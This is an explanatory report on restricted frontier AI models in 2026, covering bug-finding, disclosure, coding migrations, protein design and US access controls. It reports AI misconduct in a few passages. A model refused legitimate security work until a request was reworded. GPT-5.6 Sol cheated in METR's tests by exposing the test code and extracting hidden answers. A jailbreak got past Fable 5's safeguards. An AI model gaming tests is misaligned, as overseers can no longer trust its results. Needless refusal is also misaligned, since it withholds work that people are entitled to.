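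People decide what to scan, and they build and tune the harness. Mozilla, the developer of Firefox, gives each agent one file to search, chosen using both staff judgement and automated signals. In its core instruction, Mozilla tells the model little more than that this part of the code contains a bug, and that it should find the bug and build a test that triggers it, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Mozilla developed its harness with Opus 4.6 and other public models, so it could switch to Mythos Preview as soon as it got access. Cisco, another partner, has published the specification of its own system for others to copy.

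The partners' version of the model lacked the extra safeguards on public models, but it still refused some legitimate work, and did so inconsistently. Cloudflare saw it refuse to examine a project and then agree after an unrelated change to the project's environment. In another case, it confirmed several serious flaws but refused to write a demonstration of them until someone reworded the request.

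### Confirming that a flaw is real

A model asked to find bugs will report some whether or not the code has any. Cloudflare found that most such reports were hedged with words like "possibly", and somebody has to spend time dismissing each one. The company also got more false alarms from projects in C and C++, which let a program handle memory directly and so allow mistakes that newer languages rule out.

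Mythos Preview can settle many of these doubts by writing code that should trigger the suspected flaw, running it, and revising its hypothesis if nothing happens. Mozilla considers this ability to run tests the main reason AI searches became practical. Its earlier trials with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, which only read the code, produced too many false alarms to be worth expanding.

Cloudflare then has a second agent try to disprove each finding. This agent has a different prompt and can't report findings of its own, so its only job is to look for mistakes. Cloudflare found this far more effective than telling a single agent to be careful. The harness merges findings with the same cause. When a flaw is in shared code, more agents check every program that uses the code to see whether an outsider's input could reach the flaw. Cloudflare considers this check the most important stage.

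For open-source software, Anthropic uses six outside security firms to reproduce the findings, and the first backlog forms at this step. Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard shows that its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about 17%, and confirmed 6,009 as real.

That is a success rate of 94.2%, but the confirmed findings include flaws somebody had already reported and flaws the maintainers do not intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Anthropic also gives priority to findings that look serious, so the rate may not hold for the 31,590 candidates that no firm has reviewed.

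### Ranking severity

Mythos Preview rates each flaw from low to critical, and its ratings are often too high. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 open-source findings that it had rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real, but only 1,094 (62.4% of those checked) as high or critical.

Maintainers' ratings differ more sharply from the model's. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026), a researcher at VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, looked at published findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two grades, and the maintainers put 51.3% there. A maintainer usually knows whether anyone uses the faulty feature and how an attacker could get to it. If nine findings in ten are marked urgent, the ratings don't help much in deciding what to fix first.

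Mozilla rates the severity of flaws by fixed rules. A flaw is high if ordinary browsing could trigger it and attackers can often exploit that kind of crash, and moderate if the victim would also have to do something unusual. Staff generally don't build exploits to test whether a flaw can be exploited, because they would rather spend the time on repairs. Of the 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found for Firefox 150, Mozilla rated 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low. An attacker would usually need to combine several of the high ones to take over a computer.

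### Telling the maintainers

Anthropic reports flaws in open-source software privately and sets a deadline, after which it intends to publish the details even if no fix exists. Until then, it posts only a hash of each finding. A hash is a code computed from the details that does not reveal them but lets anyone check later that they have not changed.

The disclosure deadline is now 90 days. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* cuts it to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for the rest. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for another 14 days. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days.

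The same policy promises to agree a sustainable pace with a project before sending it large numbers of reports. Some maintainers, who were also hearing from many other people, had asked Anthropic to slow down. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reported that messages to the security inbox of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rose from about nine a month to roughly 70. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable", because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

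Anthropic tried to shorten its own queue in October with OSS Scanner, which sends findings to enrolled projects without human review, leaving maintainers to check them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service suits projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

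curl, the data-transfer program in which Mythos Preview had found one minor flaw in the spring, joined in late October. On 5 November it received 45 reports at once. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, went through the results on the blog daniel.haxx.se, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

| Maintainers' verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Security flaw, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
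| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have introduced the vulnerability it described. Stenberg concluded that the reports were high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". That seems fair, since 41 of the 45 identified something to fix. The scanner had also rated 44 of them as low severity, so its ratings did not exaggerate the danger much. curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a minor vulnerability, which lowered the number it confirmed.

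### Writing and testing the patch

Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025 and 423 in April 2026. More than 100 people contributed code, while others sorted the reports, tested the fixes and managed the releases. Mozilla said the work involved long days over several months. Most open-source projects could not find 100 people to do this.

The model can also write patches, and Anthropic says many Glasswing partners were using it to do so by June. People still have to make sure a patch does no damage. When Cloudflare let the model write its own patches, a few fixed the original flaw but quietly broke something else that depended on the code. Developers normally catch such mistakes with regression tests, which check that everything that used to work still does. Cloudflare knew of security teams that aimed to install a patch within two hours of a flaw's publication. A team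 whose regression tests take a day can meet that target only by skipping them.

curl had a similar experience with OSS Scanner. Some of the proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg described the results.

In May, Anthropic said high and critical flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. That average can only cover flaws that already had patches, which were then 75 of the 530 Anthropic had reported at those severity levels. The slower cases did not yet have patches, so the true average must be longer.

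### Getting the patch installed

The dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers have released a fix, even if few people have installed it. Developers also sometimes fix the main copy of the code, where they prepare the next version, but forget to add the fix to the versions already in use. Attackers can look for these gaps too, and Bressers (2026) notes in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, a podcast episode about research on them, that they were once very hard to find and are now very easy.

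AI does the least at this stage. The customer's own staff usually have to test an update and choose when to install it, and they now have more updates to handle. According to Anthropic, one release from Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expected the number of patches it releases to keep growing.

Cloudflare doubts that faster patching will be enough. It recommends filters that stop attacks before they reach the application, designs that keep a flaw in one part from exposing the others, and a way to install a fix everywhere at once. Cloudflare sells some of these protections, but Mozilla's experience supports the general idea. Mozilla had redesigned part of Firefox to block a method that several researchers had used to escape the browser's sandbox. The AI agents tried that method many times and failed, according to Mozilla's logs.

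### What the partners found

Mozilla and Cloudflare have published the fullest accounts. Neither gives the cost of the search.

| | Mozilla | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|
| Code examined | Firefox | More than 50 repositories |
| Findings | 271 flaws, 180 of them high severity | 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical |
| False alarms | No rate given | Fewer than from human testers, in Cloudflare's view; no rate given |
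| Earlier or rival models | 22 flaws with Opus 4.6 | Found a fair number of the same bugs |
| Source of the figures | Mozilla | Anthropic for the findings and false alarms, Cloudflare for the rest |

The figure of 22 for Opus 4.6 comes from an April post by Mozilla, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Mythos Preview's total is about twelve times as high, but the later search had better tools as well as a better model, because Mozilla built its harness only after fixing the first flaws that Anthropic had sent it.

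Mozilla's breakdown of its April fixes includes, besides the 271 flaws, about 37 more that the harness found with Mythos Preview and about 37 that it found with other models. Mythos Preview therefore accounted for roughly eight times as many of that month's fixes as all the other models together. However, Mozilla did not report how much searching each model did, and it presumably relied most on the newest one.

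Cloudflare ran other leading models through the same harness, which makes its comparison fairer, although it gave no numbers. Those models could find an interesting bug and explain why it mattered, but unlike Mythos Preview, they tended to stop before proving that an attacker could use it. This matches the April test results.

The total of more than 10,000 flaws is harder to assess because it comes largely from the partners' own counts, and Anthropic has not published how many of those flaws the partners confirmed or fixed. Anthropic did report that most partners had each found hundreds within a month, and that several were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

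### The published cases

Anthropic promised in April to report publicly within 90 days, and published its first update after 45. It held back most of the partners' findings because users had not yet installed fixes. The best-known examples are therefore still the three flaws announced at the launch, which the maintainers had already patched.

The OpenBSD flaw was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine, which interrupts its service. The FFmpeg flaw was 16 years old, but Anthropic's announcement did not describe what an attacker could have done with it. Anthropic gave no age for the Linux flaws, which had the worst consequence described because they could give an attacker complete control of a machine, including the ability to read or change everything on it.

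The May update described a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificates that browsers and other programs use to recognise a genuine website, so a fake bank site could have looked legitimate. The maintainers have fixed it. Mozilla also published 12 bug reports much earlier than it normally would, including one on a 20-year-old bug in its browser.

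### How many open-source flaws have patches

Coopersmith (2026) recorded the first figures for reports and patches in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list. The table compares them with the latest figures.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
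| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch has doubled, but only to one in eight. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without outside review, and some of those are probably mistaken and need no patch. Anthropic may also miss fixes that maintainers release without announcing them.

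Companies repair their own code much faster than open-source code gets repaired, because they can change it themselves, while an open-source fix usually has to wait for a volunteer. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, customers used Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview, which suggests that getting flaws fixed depends more on control over the code than on the strength of the model.

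VulnCheck, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), reads the dashboard much more harshly and counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since September. Poireault (2026) repeated the count in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. But 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger of individual findings. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German article that compared the two sets of figures, points out that the dashboard lists 629 patches, including those 217. The dashboard listed 421 in September, so by that measure maintainers released about 208 patches in two months.

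Anthropic defines the 1,654 duplicates in the ledger as findings that match another of its own. VulnCheck, however, also takes them as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic withheld them. The duplicates are still a problem, because Anthropic had already sent many of them to maintainers, who then had to read two reports about one bug.

VulnCheck also counts only 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, or 0.5% of this year's total. Entries are a poor measure of the number of flaws. Mozilla grouped 316 Firefox bugs, most of them found with Mythos Preview, into three entries. Flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products don't appear in Anthropic's ledger.

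In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called it a big problem that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. The ledger partly addresses this, because once Anthropic publishes a finding, anyone can check it against its hash. There is still no such record for the 10,000 flaws the partners found.

### Whether faster finding helps attackers

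A large backlog of discovered flaws can help attackers, even though the flaws existed before the search. In May, Anthropic had 827 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity that it had not yet reported, and that list would be valuable to a thief. Attackers can also find clues in repairs. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public hints about a flaw into a working exploit, so keeping the details secret until the fix is ready protects users less well than it did.

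Anthropic's new deadlines make this more pressing. If it reports a serious flaw on 2 January 2027, it aims to publish the details by 1 February, or by 15 February with an extension. Under the old rule, the maintainers would have had until early April. A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers with similar models will soon find the same flaw, and it may push slow projects to act. But if the maintainer is a volunteer with dozens of reports waiting, the only effect may be that the details are published before the fix.

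The usual reply is that somebody else would find the flaws anyway. Stenberg thought this was true of the 45 reports on curl, since many people now have capable models and harnesses. Garrity found 18 published cases in which the maintainers had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it. These cases are good evidence that other people find the same flaws, and attackers can find them too. That is a reason to search early, but it also makes it more dangerous to wait a long time before reporting a flaw.

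There is little sign so far that the backlog has led to a wave of attacks. VulnCheck knows of attackers using only two of the 442 catalogued flaws. It takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but the number could also be low because defenders fixed flaws before attackers learned of them. The count also leaves out the still-secret flaws that the objection is about.

Mozilla is the most optimistic about the outcome. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, said that defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all", as The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reported. This could be true of code that nobody changes, but any change can introduce a new flaw, and curl's developers made over 300 changes in little more than three weeks this autumn. Holley's hope therefore depends on catching flaws before release.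 Mozilla plans to scan each change to Firefox as developers add it, and some Glasswing partners already run similar checks.

Someone still has to clear the existing backlog. Several groups formed in 2026 to help, and Poireault's survey of them describes how they divide the work:

- **Gold Eagle**, a US government programme launched in July, is meant to collect reports of flaws and coordinate repairs for open-source software and critical infrastructure.
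- **Akrites**, from the Linux Foundation, coordinates fixes for open-source projects.
- **Lightwell**, from IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat, concentrates on the versions of open-source packages that Red Hat's business customers run.
- **OSERA** brings together financial companies that depend on open-source software.

The security company Chainguard started a similar project, Athena, in June. Its head of information security, Quincy Castro, said banks with access to leading models had come to the company with flaws "they are not equipped to fix". Access to the models had helped the banks find more flaws, but they lacked the staff to deal with them.

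Anthropic supports Akrites and Gold Eagle. Its Defender Advantage Fund provides credits for using Claude. These credits can fund more draft patches but can't pay maintainers to review them. Anthropic's work with Alpha-Omega more directly addresses the shortage of maintainers' time, because it helps them sort and process the reports they receive.

Another option is to report fewer flaws. KIberblick's publisher runs a small AI search that checks every finding and attaches evidence maintainers can reproduce. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and the maintainers have fixed 80% of them. A search that small leaves most of the world's software unexamined, and Anthropic's reports went to 680 projects, many of them probably busier than those 15. But the difference between 80% and 12% is large enough to suggest that maintainers get more done with a few well-checked reports than with a long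 list.

curl has dealt with the load by giving up some secrecy. Since 26 October, it has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, where attackers can read them but anyone can also help to check them and write the fix.

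## How partners use it for coding, agents and research

A company that makes accounting software can't get access to Mythos to help write it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos access*, the page where organisations register interest in the model, lists only two fields, cybersecurity and life sciences research. The company's security team can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, but its other programmers have to use Fable.

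Programmers lose little by using Fable instead of Mythos, because the two perform the same when no safeguard triggers. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists scores of 80.3% for Mythos 5 and 80% for Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real programming problems. Biologists lose far more, and OpenAI left Fable 5 out of a genomics test on the same page because the model refused most of the questions.

A software company can still get early access, in which a lab lets selected customers use a model for a short time before launch. The advantage ends when the model goes on sale. Approved biologists and security teams have standing access, which continues after launch and lifts some safeguards for their field. Labs benefit from early access too. According to Anthropic's *Behind the model launch*, testers' feedback influences which version of a model the company releases. Testers also provide quotes for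 the announcement.

### Stripe's migration

The best-known report from the early testing of Fable 5 comes from Stripe, a payments company with 50 million lines of Ruby code. Anthropic reported in its June announcement that Fable 5 completed a migration across this code in a day, and that a whole team would have needed over two months to do it by hand. A migration replaces something, such as an outdated component, throughout a program while keeping the program working as before.

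The two months are an estimate, since no team did the same job by hand for comparison. Stripe made the claim, Anthropic published it, and The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* repeated it without an independent check. The announcement leaves out what the model changed, how many lines it altered, whether the tests passed, how long engineers spent reviewing the work, what it cost and whether anything broke afterwards. It also doesn't mention whether an older model had tried the same migration.

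The 50 million lines figure is the size of Stripe's code and doesn't show how difficult the change was. Stripe's *Formatting an entire 25 million line codebase overnight* describes how two engineers ran rubyfmt, an ordinary program that tidies the layout of Ruby code, over 25 million lines in one night. The two-month estimate suggests that the migration needed more judgement than reformatting, but outsiders can't assess how much more unless Stripe publishes the details.

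Stripe also had experience with such work. Anthropic's *Stripe deploys Claude Code to 1,370 engineers with zero-configuration enterprise rollout* describes an earlier migration of 10,000 lines from Scala to Java, which took four days instead of an estimated ten engineering weeks. A company new to these tools might not get the same result from Fable 5 on its first day.

### A migration with published details

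Jarred Sumner's rewrite of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, is much better documented. Sumner moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, that he works there, and that he used a pre-release version of Fable 5 for much of the job. He is therefore not an outside partner, but the method would work for any Fable customer. Anthropic (2026) describes the steps:

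1. Sumner and Claude wrote a rulebook for translating Zig into Rust, and a list of places where the languages differ too much for direct translation.
2. One agent translated three files by the rulebook, and another translated them as an experienced Rust programmer would. A third compared the results and wrote new rules. This exposed two serious problems before they could spread to all 1,448 files.
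3. Agents translated the remaining files while others looked for mistakes. When a mistake kept recurring, Sumner changed the rulebook and had the agents translate the affected files again.
4. Agents worked through the compiler's errors, then the crashes, then the failed tests, until the whole test suite passed.

About 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel for 11 days and wrote over a million lines of code, according to The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5*. The code Sumner merged broke 19 things that used to work, and the team has since fixed them. In a test of 2,000 repeated builds, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes. About 4% of the code is in "unsafe" blocks, where Rust relaxes some of its protections. Willison (2026) noted that Claude Code had been running on the new version for nearly a month, and Sumner said "barely anyone noticed" the change.

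At Fable 5's prices, the tokens would have cost a customer about $165,000: $59,000 for new input, $34,500 for output and $72,000 for rereading stored input. Anthropic has since cut its prices, especially for stored input, so the same tokens would cost about $89,000 on Fable 5.2. Sumner estimated that a human team would have needed about a year. Bun's code is public, so outsiders can judge the result.

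Bun was unusually well suited to this approach because its large test suite was written in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could run on the old and new versions. Mike Krieger, who co-leads Anthropic Labs, had no such suite when he moved an internal tool from Python to TypeScript. He had Claude build a script that ran seven realistic scenarios on both versions and compared the results. He ran the whole migration three times and discarded the first two attempts. He used Claude Sonnet, a cheaper model, for most of the translation, which suggests that a company with early access to a flagship model may need it only for planning and review.

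### What other early testers reported

Silas Alberti, head of research at Cognition, left Fable 5 working overnight and found that it had made real progress over eight hours. Earlier models had stayed on task for an hour at most, he said in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026). Fable 5 scored about 30% on the hardest part of Cognition's own coding benchmark, up from around 10% for the previous Opus model. Alberti's team at first suspected a bug. They had seen models do well on tests and then fail in use, so they believed the result only after their engineers had worked with the model.

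Cursor sells a coding tool that supports models from all the major labs, so it has less reason to favour one of them. Its benchmark imitates the vague requests programmers make, such as an error report followed by the word "fix". Fable 5 set a new high of 72.9% on it. Nate Schmidt, who runs the tests, told Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* that the team read the model's reasoning to check whether it had cheated, and concluded that it had solved the problems legitimately.

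Schmidt also asked Fable 5 to land a rocket on the moon in a space-flight simulator. A Claude Opus model had failed after more than twelve hours. Fable 5 succeeded in a couple of hours, after sending a test flight into orbit to collect data. The test flight is a good example of planning, but the comparison is based on one run of each model. Schmidt recommends Fable when the route to a solution is unknown, and cheaper models when it is clear.

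Fable 5's advantage on Cursor's benchmark didn't last long. In September, Anthropic listed 70.5% for Fable 5 and 70.0% for the cheaper Opus 5 on a numbered release of the test. In the same announcement, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 had found the cause of a rare crash at the investment firm Millennium, which its engineers and other models had failed to explain for several years. A customer can confirm a claim like this more easily than an estimate of time saved, because the crash should stop once the cause is fixed.

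Anthropic chose and published all these accounts, and a customer whose trial went badly would be less likely to appear. The accounts are reasonable evidence of what the model can do for skilled users when things go well, but not of how often it fails, which a company needs to know before it leaves an agent to work overnight.

### Partners in the GPT-5.6 preview

Selected partners had access to GPT-5.6 Sol through the API and Codex for 13 days before the public did, during a limited release that the US government had requested. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the preview also tested the safeguards. OpenAI wanted to know whether honest users could still finish their normal work when a classifier might pause an answer for a larger model to review.

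The preview introduced a mode called ultra, which by default divides a task among four agents working in parallel. It uses more tokens but finishes demanding work sooner. Ultra raised Sol's score from 88.8% to 91.9% on a test of command-line work and from 90.4% to 92.2% on a test of finding information online. These gains are small because Sol's scores were already high. Ultra should save the most time on jobs like the Bun rewrite, where agents can work on different files without waiting for one another.

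Lovable, whose customers build apps by describing them, found that GPT-5.6 needed about 25% fewer steps than the previous model and got stuck 15% less often. The comparison is more informative than most testimonials because it covers routine use and includes failures, although Lovable did not publish how many projects there were or how it chose them.

Opinions outside OpenAI's announcements were more mixed. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) noted that many of the most enthusiastic reviews came from OpenAI's employees and that there was little independent review. The investor Matt Shumer called GPT-5.6 an amazing model but found Fable "quite a bit better" on almost every task. Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot company T3 Chat, praised how it used computers and complained of going "insane" after losing access. A lab can end a trial before the model is on sale, so a company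 that builds early access into its daily work risks losing a tool it relies on.

### How long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete

METR measured Sol's "time horizon", which is how long a task it can complete with a 50% success rate, in hours of a human expert's time. AISI's estimate of task length uses the same unit but an 80% success rate. The time horizon is not how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, so Alberti's eight hours and METR's figures measure different things.

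METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long an expert needs for each software task, then fits a logistic curve to predict the model's chance of success. Such a curve can take this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time an expert takes, h is the time horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

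Sol's result depended on what METR did with cheating. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the tests it was supposed to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup, and calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
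|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The top of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks. Sol could do most of the remaining tasks, and many values of h fit such results almost equally well. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from OpenAI's other test results and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

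The 11.3-hour estimate is probably the most useful of the three for a partner, because software that passes its tests by cheating is useless. The estimate may be too low, since Sol might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on if cheating had been impossible. A horizon of 11.3 hours also means that Sol fails half of the tasks of that length.

METR's evaluation was not fully independent, because OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions. The evaluation is still better evidence than the testimonials, because METR chose the tasks and published a result that was awkward for OpenAI. The cheating also shows why the Bun method needs good tests and separate reviewers, since agents that work until every test passes may find ways to pass without doing the work.

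### Protein design

Anthropic's own scientists, rather than outside partners, produced the first life-science results with Mythos 5. Its protein designers gave the model specialist software and had it design binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a target protein. Many drugs work by attaching to a target protein. Mythos 5 chose the binding sites, ran the software and recovered from errors without human help. Anthropic reported in June that nine of the 14 targets yielded strong candidates for drug design, and that the model sped up parts of the process about tenfold. It did not publish laboratory measurements for those candidates at the time.

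The first laboratory results came in August from a different study, which used Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested 1,320 designs. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that 354 of them bound, with binders found for 14 of the 15 targets. The last row of the table comes from a further test in September.

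| Model | Setup | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | All targets in one 48-hour session | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview | All targets in one 48-hour session | 26.7% |
| Mythos Preview | A separate 24-hour session for each target | 35.1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 12 targets | Nearly 50% |

Anthropic gives 10–15% as typical for the field. The first two rows offer the fairest comparison between the models. In them, Mythos Preview, the restricted flagship, led Opus 4.8, which is on general sale, by only four points. Opus 4.8 succeeded on TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation, where Mythos Preview failed. Neither found a confirmed binder for maltose-binding protein in 90 attempts. The separate sessions did better partly because they had nearly three times as much computing time available per target.

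Computing time and expert advice also complicate the comparison with the rest of the field. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, notes that Claude relied on specialist models that protein designers already use and was guided by a prompt of about 30,000 tokens on how to run such a project. Horsman thinks the real advance is that non-experts can now run these tools in plain language. That seems right, but they would also have to pay for the computing. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) acknowledges that the study allowed up to $10,000 of computing per target, more than most protein designers can afford.

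A binder is also only the first step towards a drug. Some of the other laboratory work doesn't need a restricted model. In August, Opus 5 analysed a chemical sample's raw data in under 25 minutes and measured its purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%.

### Hypotheses and outside results

Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5 could suggest new ideas in molecular biology. In a blind comparison, scientists preferred its hypotheses to those of Opus models about 80% of the time. However, the scientists were Anthropic employees, the company did not publish how many hypotheses they compared, and a hypothesis that scientists prefer may still turn out to be wrong.

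Experiments are a better test of the hypotheses, and Anthropic has taken several into the laboratory. An outside group working independently on the same problem supported one, about a protein in the bacterium *E. coli*. It is hard to tell how much one success means without knowing how many other hypotheses failed.

Outside researchers have contributed to some of the later work, but mostly not as users of Mythos. Dyno Therapeutics supplied unpublished data for a test in which Mythos-class models predicted how changes to a virus used in gene therapy would affect its outer shell. Citrini Research, a financial research firm, helped develop prompts for a project on scorpion venom. According to Anthropic's *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026), outside laboratories tested 211 designs from that project, but these came from an internal research model that partners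 can't use.

The outside life scientists in Anthropic's access programme don't appear to have published any results with Mythos yet, so the evidence for giving biologists standing access comes mainly from Anthropic's own studies. A protein design competition that Anthropic and Adaptyv Bio announced in September could provide broader evidence. It offers up to $1 million in Claude credits, as well as laboratory tests for over 5,000 designs, almost four times as many as in the August study.

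## How governments decide who gets access

In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own partners. By the end of June, the US government was approving lists of customers for both companies.

| Date in 2026 | Government action | Legal basis | Order or request | Who went without | Access began or returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order on early access to new models | The president's general powers | Voluntary for labs | Nobody | Not applicable |
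| 12 June | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Order | All users worldwide | Fable 5 on 1 July |
| 26 June | Partial clearance of Mythos 5 | The same controls, with a licence exemption | Permission | Partners not on the approved list | From 26 June for more than 100 US organisations |
| 26 June | Limited preview of GPT-5.6 | None; OpenAI linked it to the executive order | Request | Everyone except about 20 companies at first | 9 July |

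### The executive order

President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for AI companies. A company would first ask whether a model it was developing counted as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects sensitive government networks, would decide using classified tests of the model's hacking ability. The company could then give the government access for up to 30 days before any other partner got the model, and work with officials to choose which "trusted partners" came next.

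The government would therefore get a new model before the companies that defend most of the world's software. A month is a long delay because a rival can release a comparable model within weeks. If every American lab waited equally long, none would fall behind the others, but defenders would lose up to a month of their lead over open-weight models.

The order also tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The labs had mostly chosen these organisations' suppliers instead. The order's section on new models may not be read as authorising compulsory licensing. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that infighting over how restrictive and mandatory the scheme should be had delayed the order for weeks.

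### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a different law to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had launched three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

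The directive was a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Reuters saw a copy, and Dawn published its report as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. He required a licence for any export and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaches. He cited the 2018 act's powers over emerging technologies as his authority. An export control expert said the Commerce Department had never used those powers before.

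Other experts doubted that the law applied. Customers abroad receive Claude's answers over the internet while the model stays on servers run by Anthropic or its cloud partners, and export rules do not control this kind of remote access. Anthropic complied and negotiated, which left the legal question open. The order was also unprecedented in covering every foreign national in the world. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department regularly sends private letters restricting exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but those letters concern particular buyers.

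The government acted after learning how researchers at Amazon had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a transparent process set out in law.

A ban based on nationality was a poor remedy for a jailbreak, because an American criminal could use the same jailbreak and a foreign spy could use an American's account. The ban also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had the relevant filters lifted, so they didn't need a jailbreak. A better reason to control Mythos is that a foreign partner might pass on its access, but the evidence Anthropic described concerned only Fable.

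A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. If that is right, official approval did not prevent the dispute and protected customers for only three days.

On Sunday 14 June, security and technology executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google asked Lutnick to lift the ban. Reuters reported more than 80 signatories, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported more than a hundred. The executives argued that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders" without a risk that justified it.

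### More than 100 organisations get Mythos 5 back

The US government first eased its restrictions on 26 June, when Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" on the risks and could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026). The approved group had more than 100 members, including large companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). That was roughly half the number of firms, about 200, that had been using Mythos models through Project Glasswing earlier that month.

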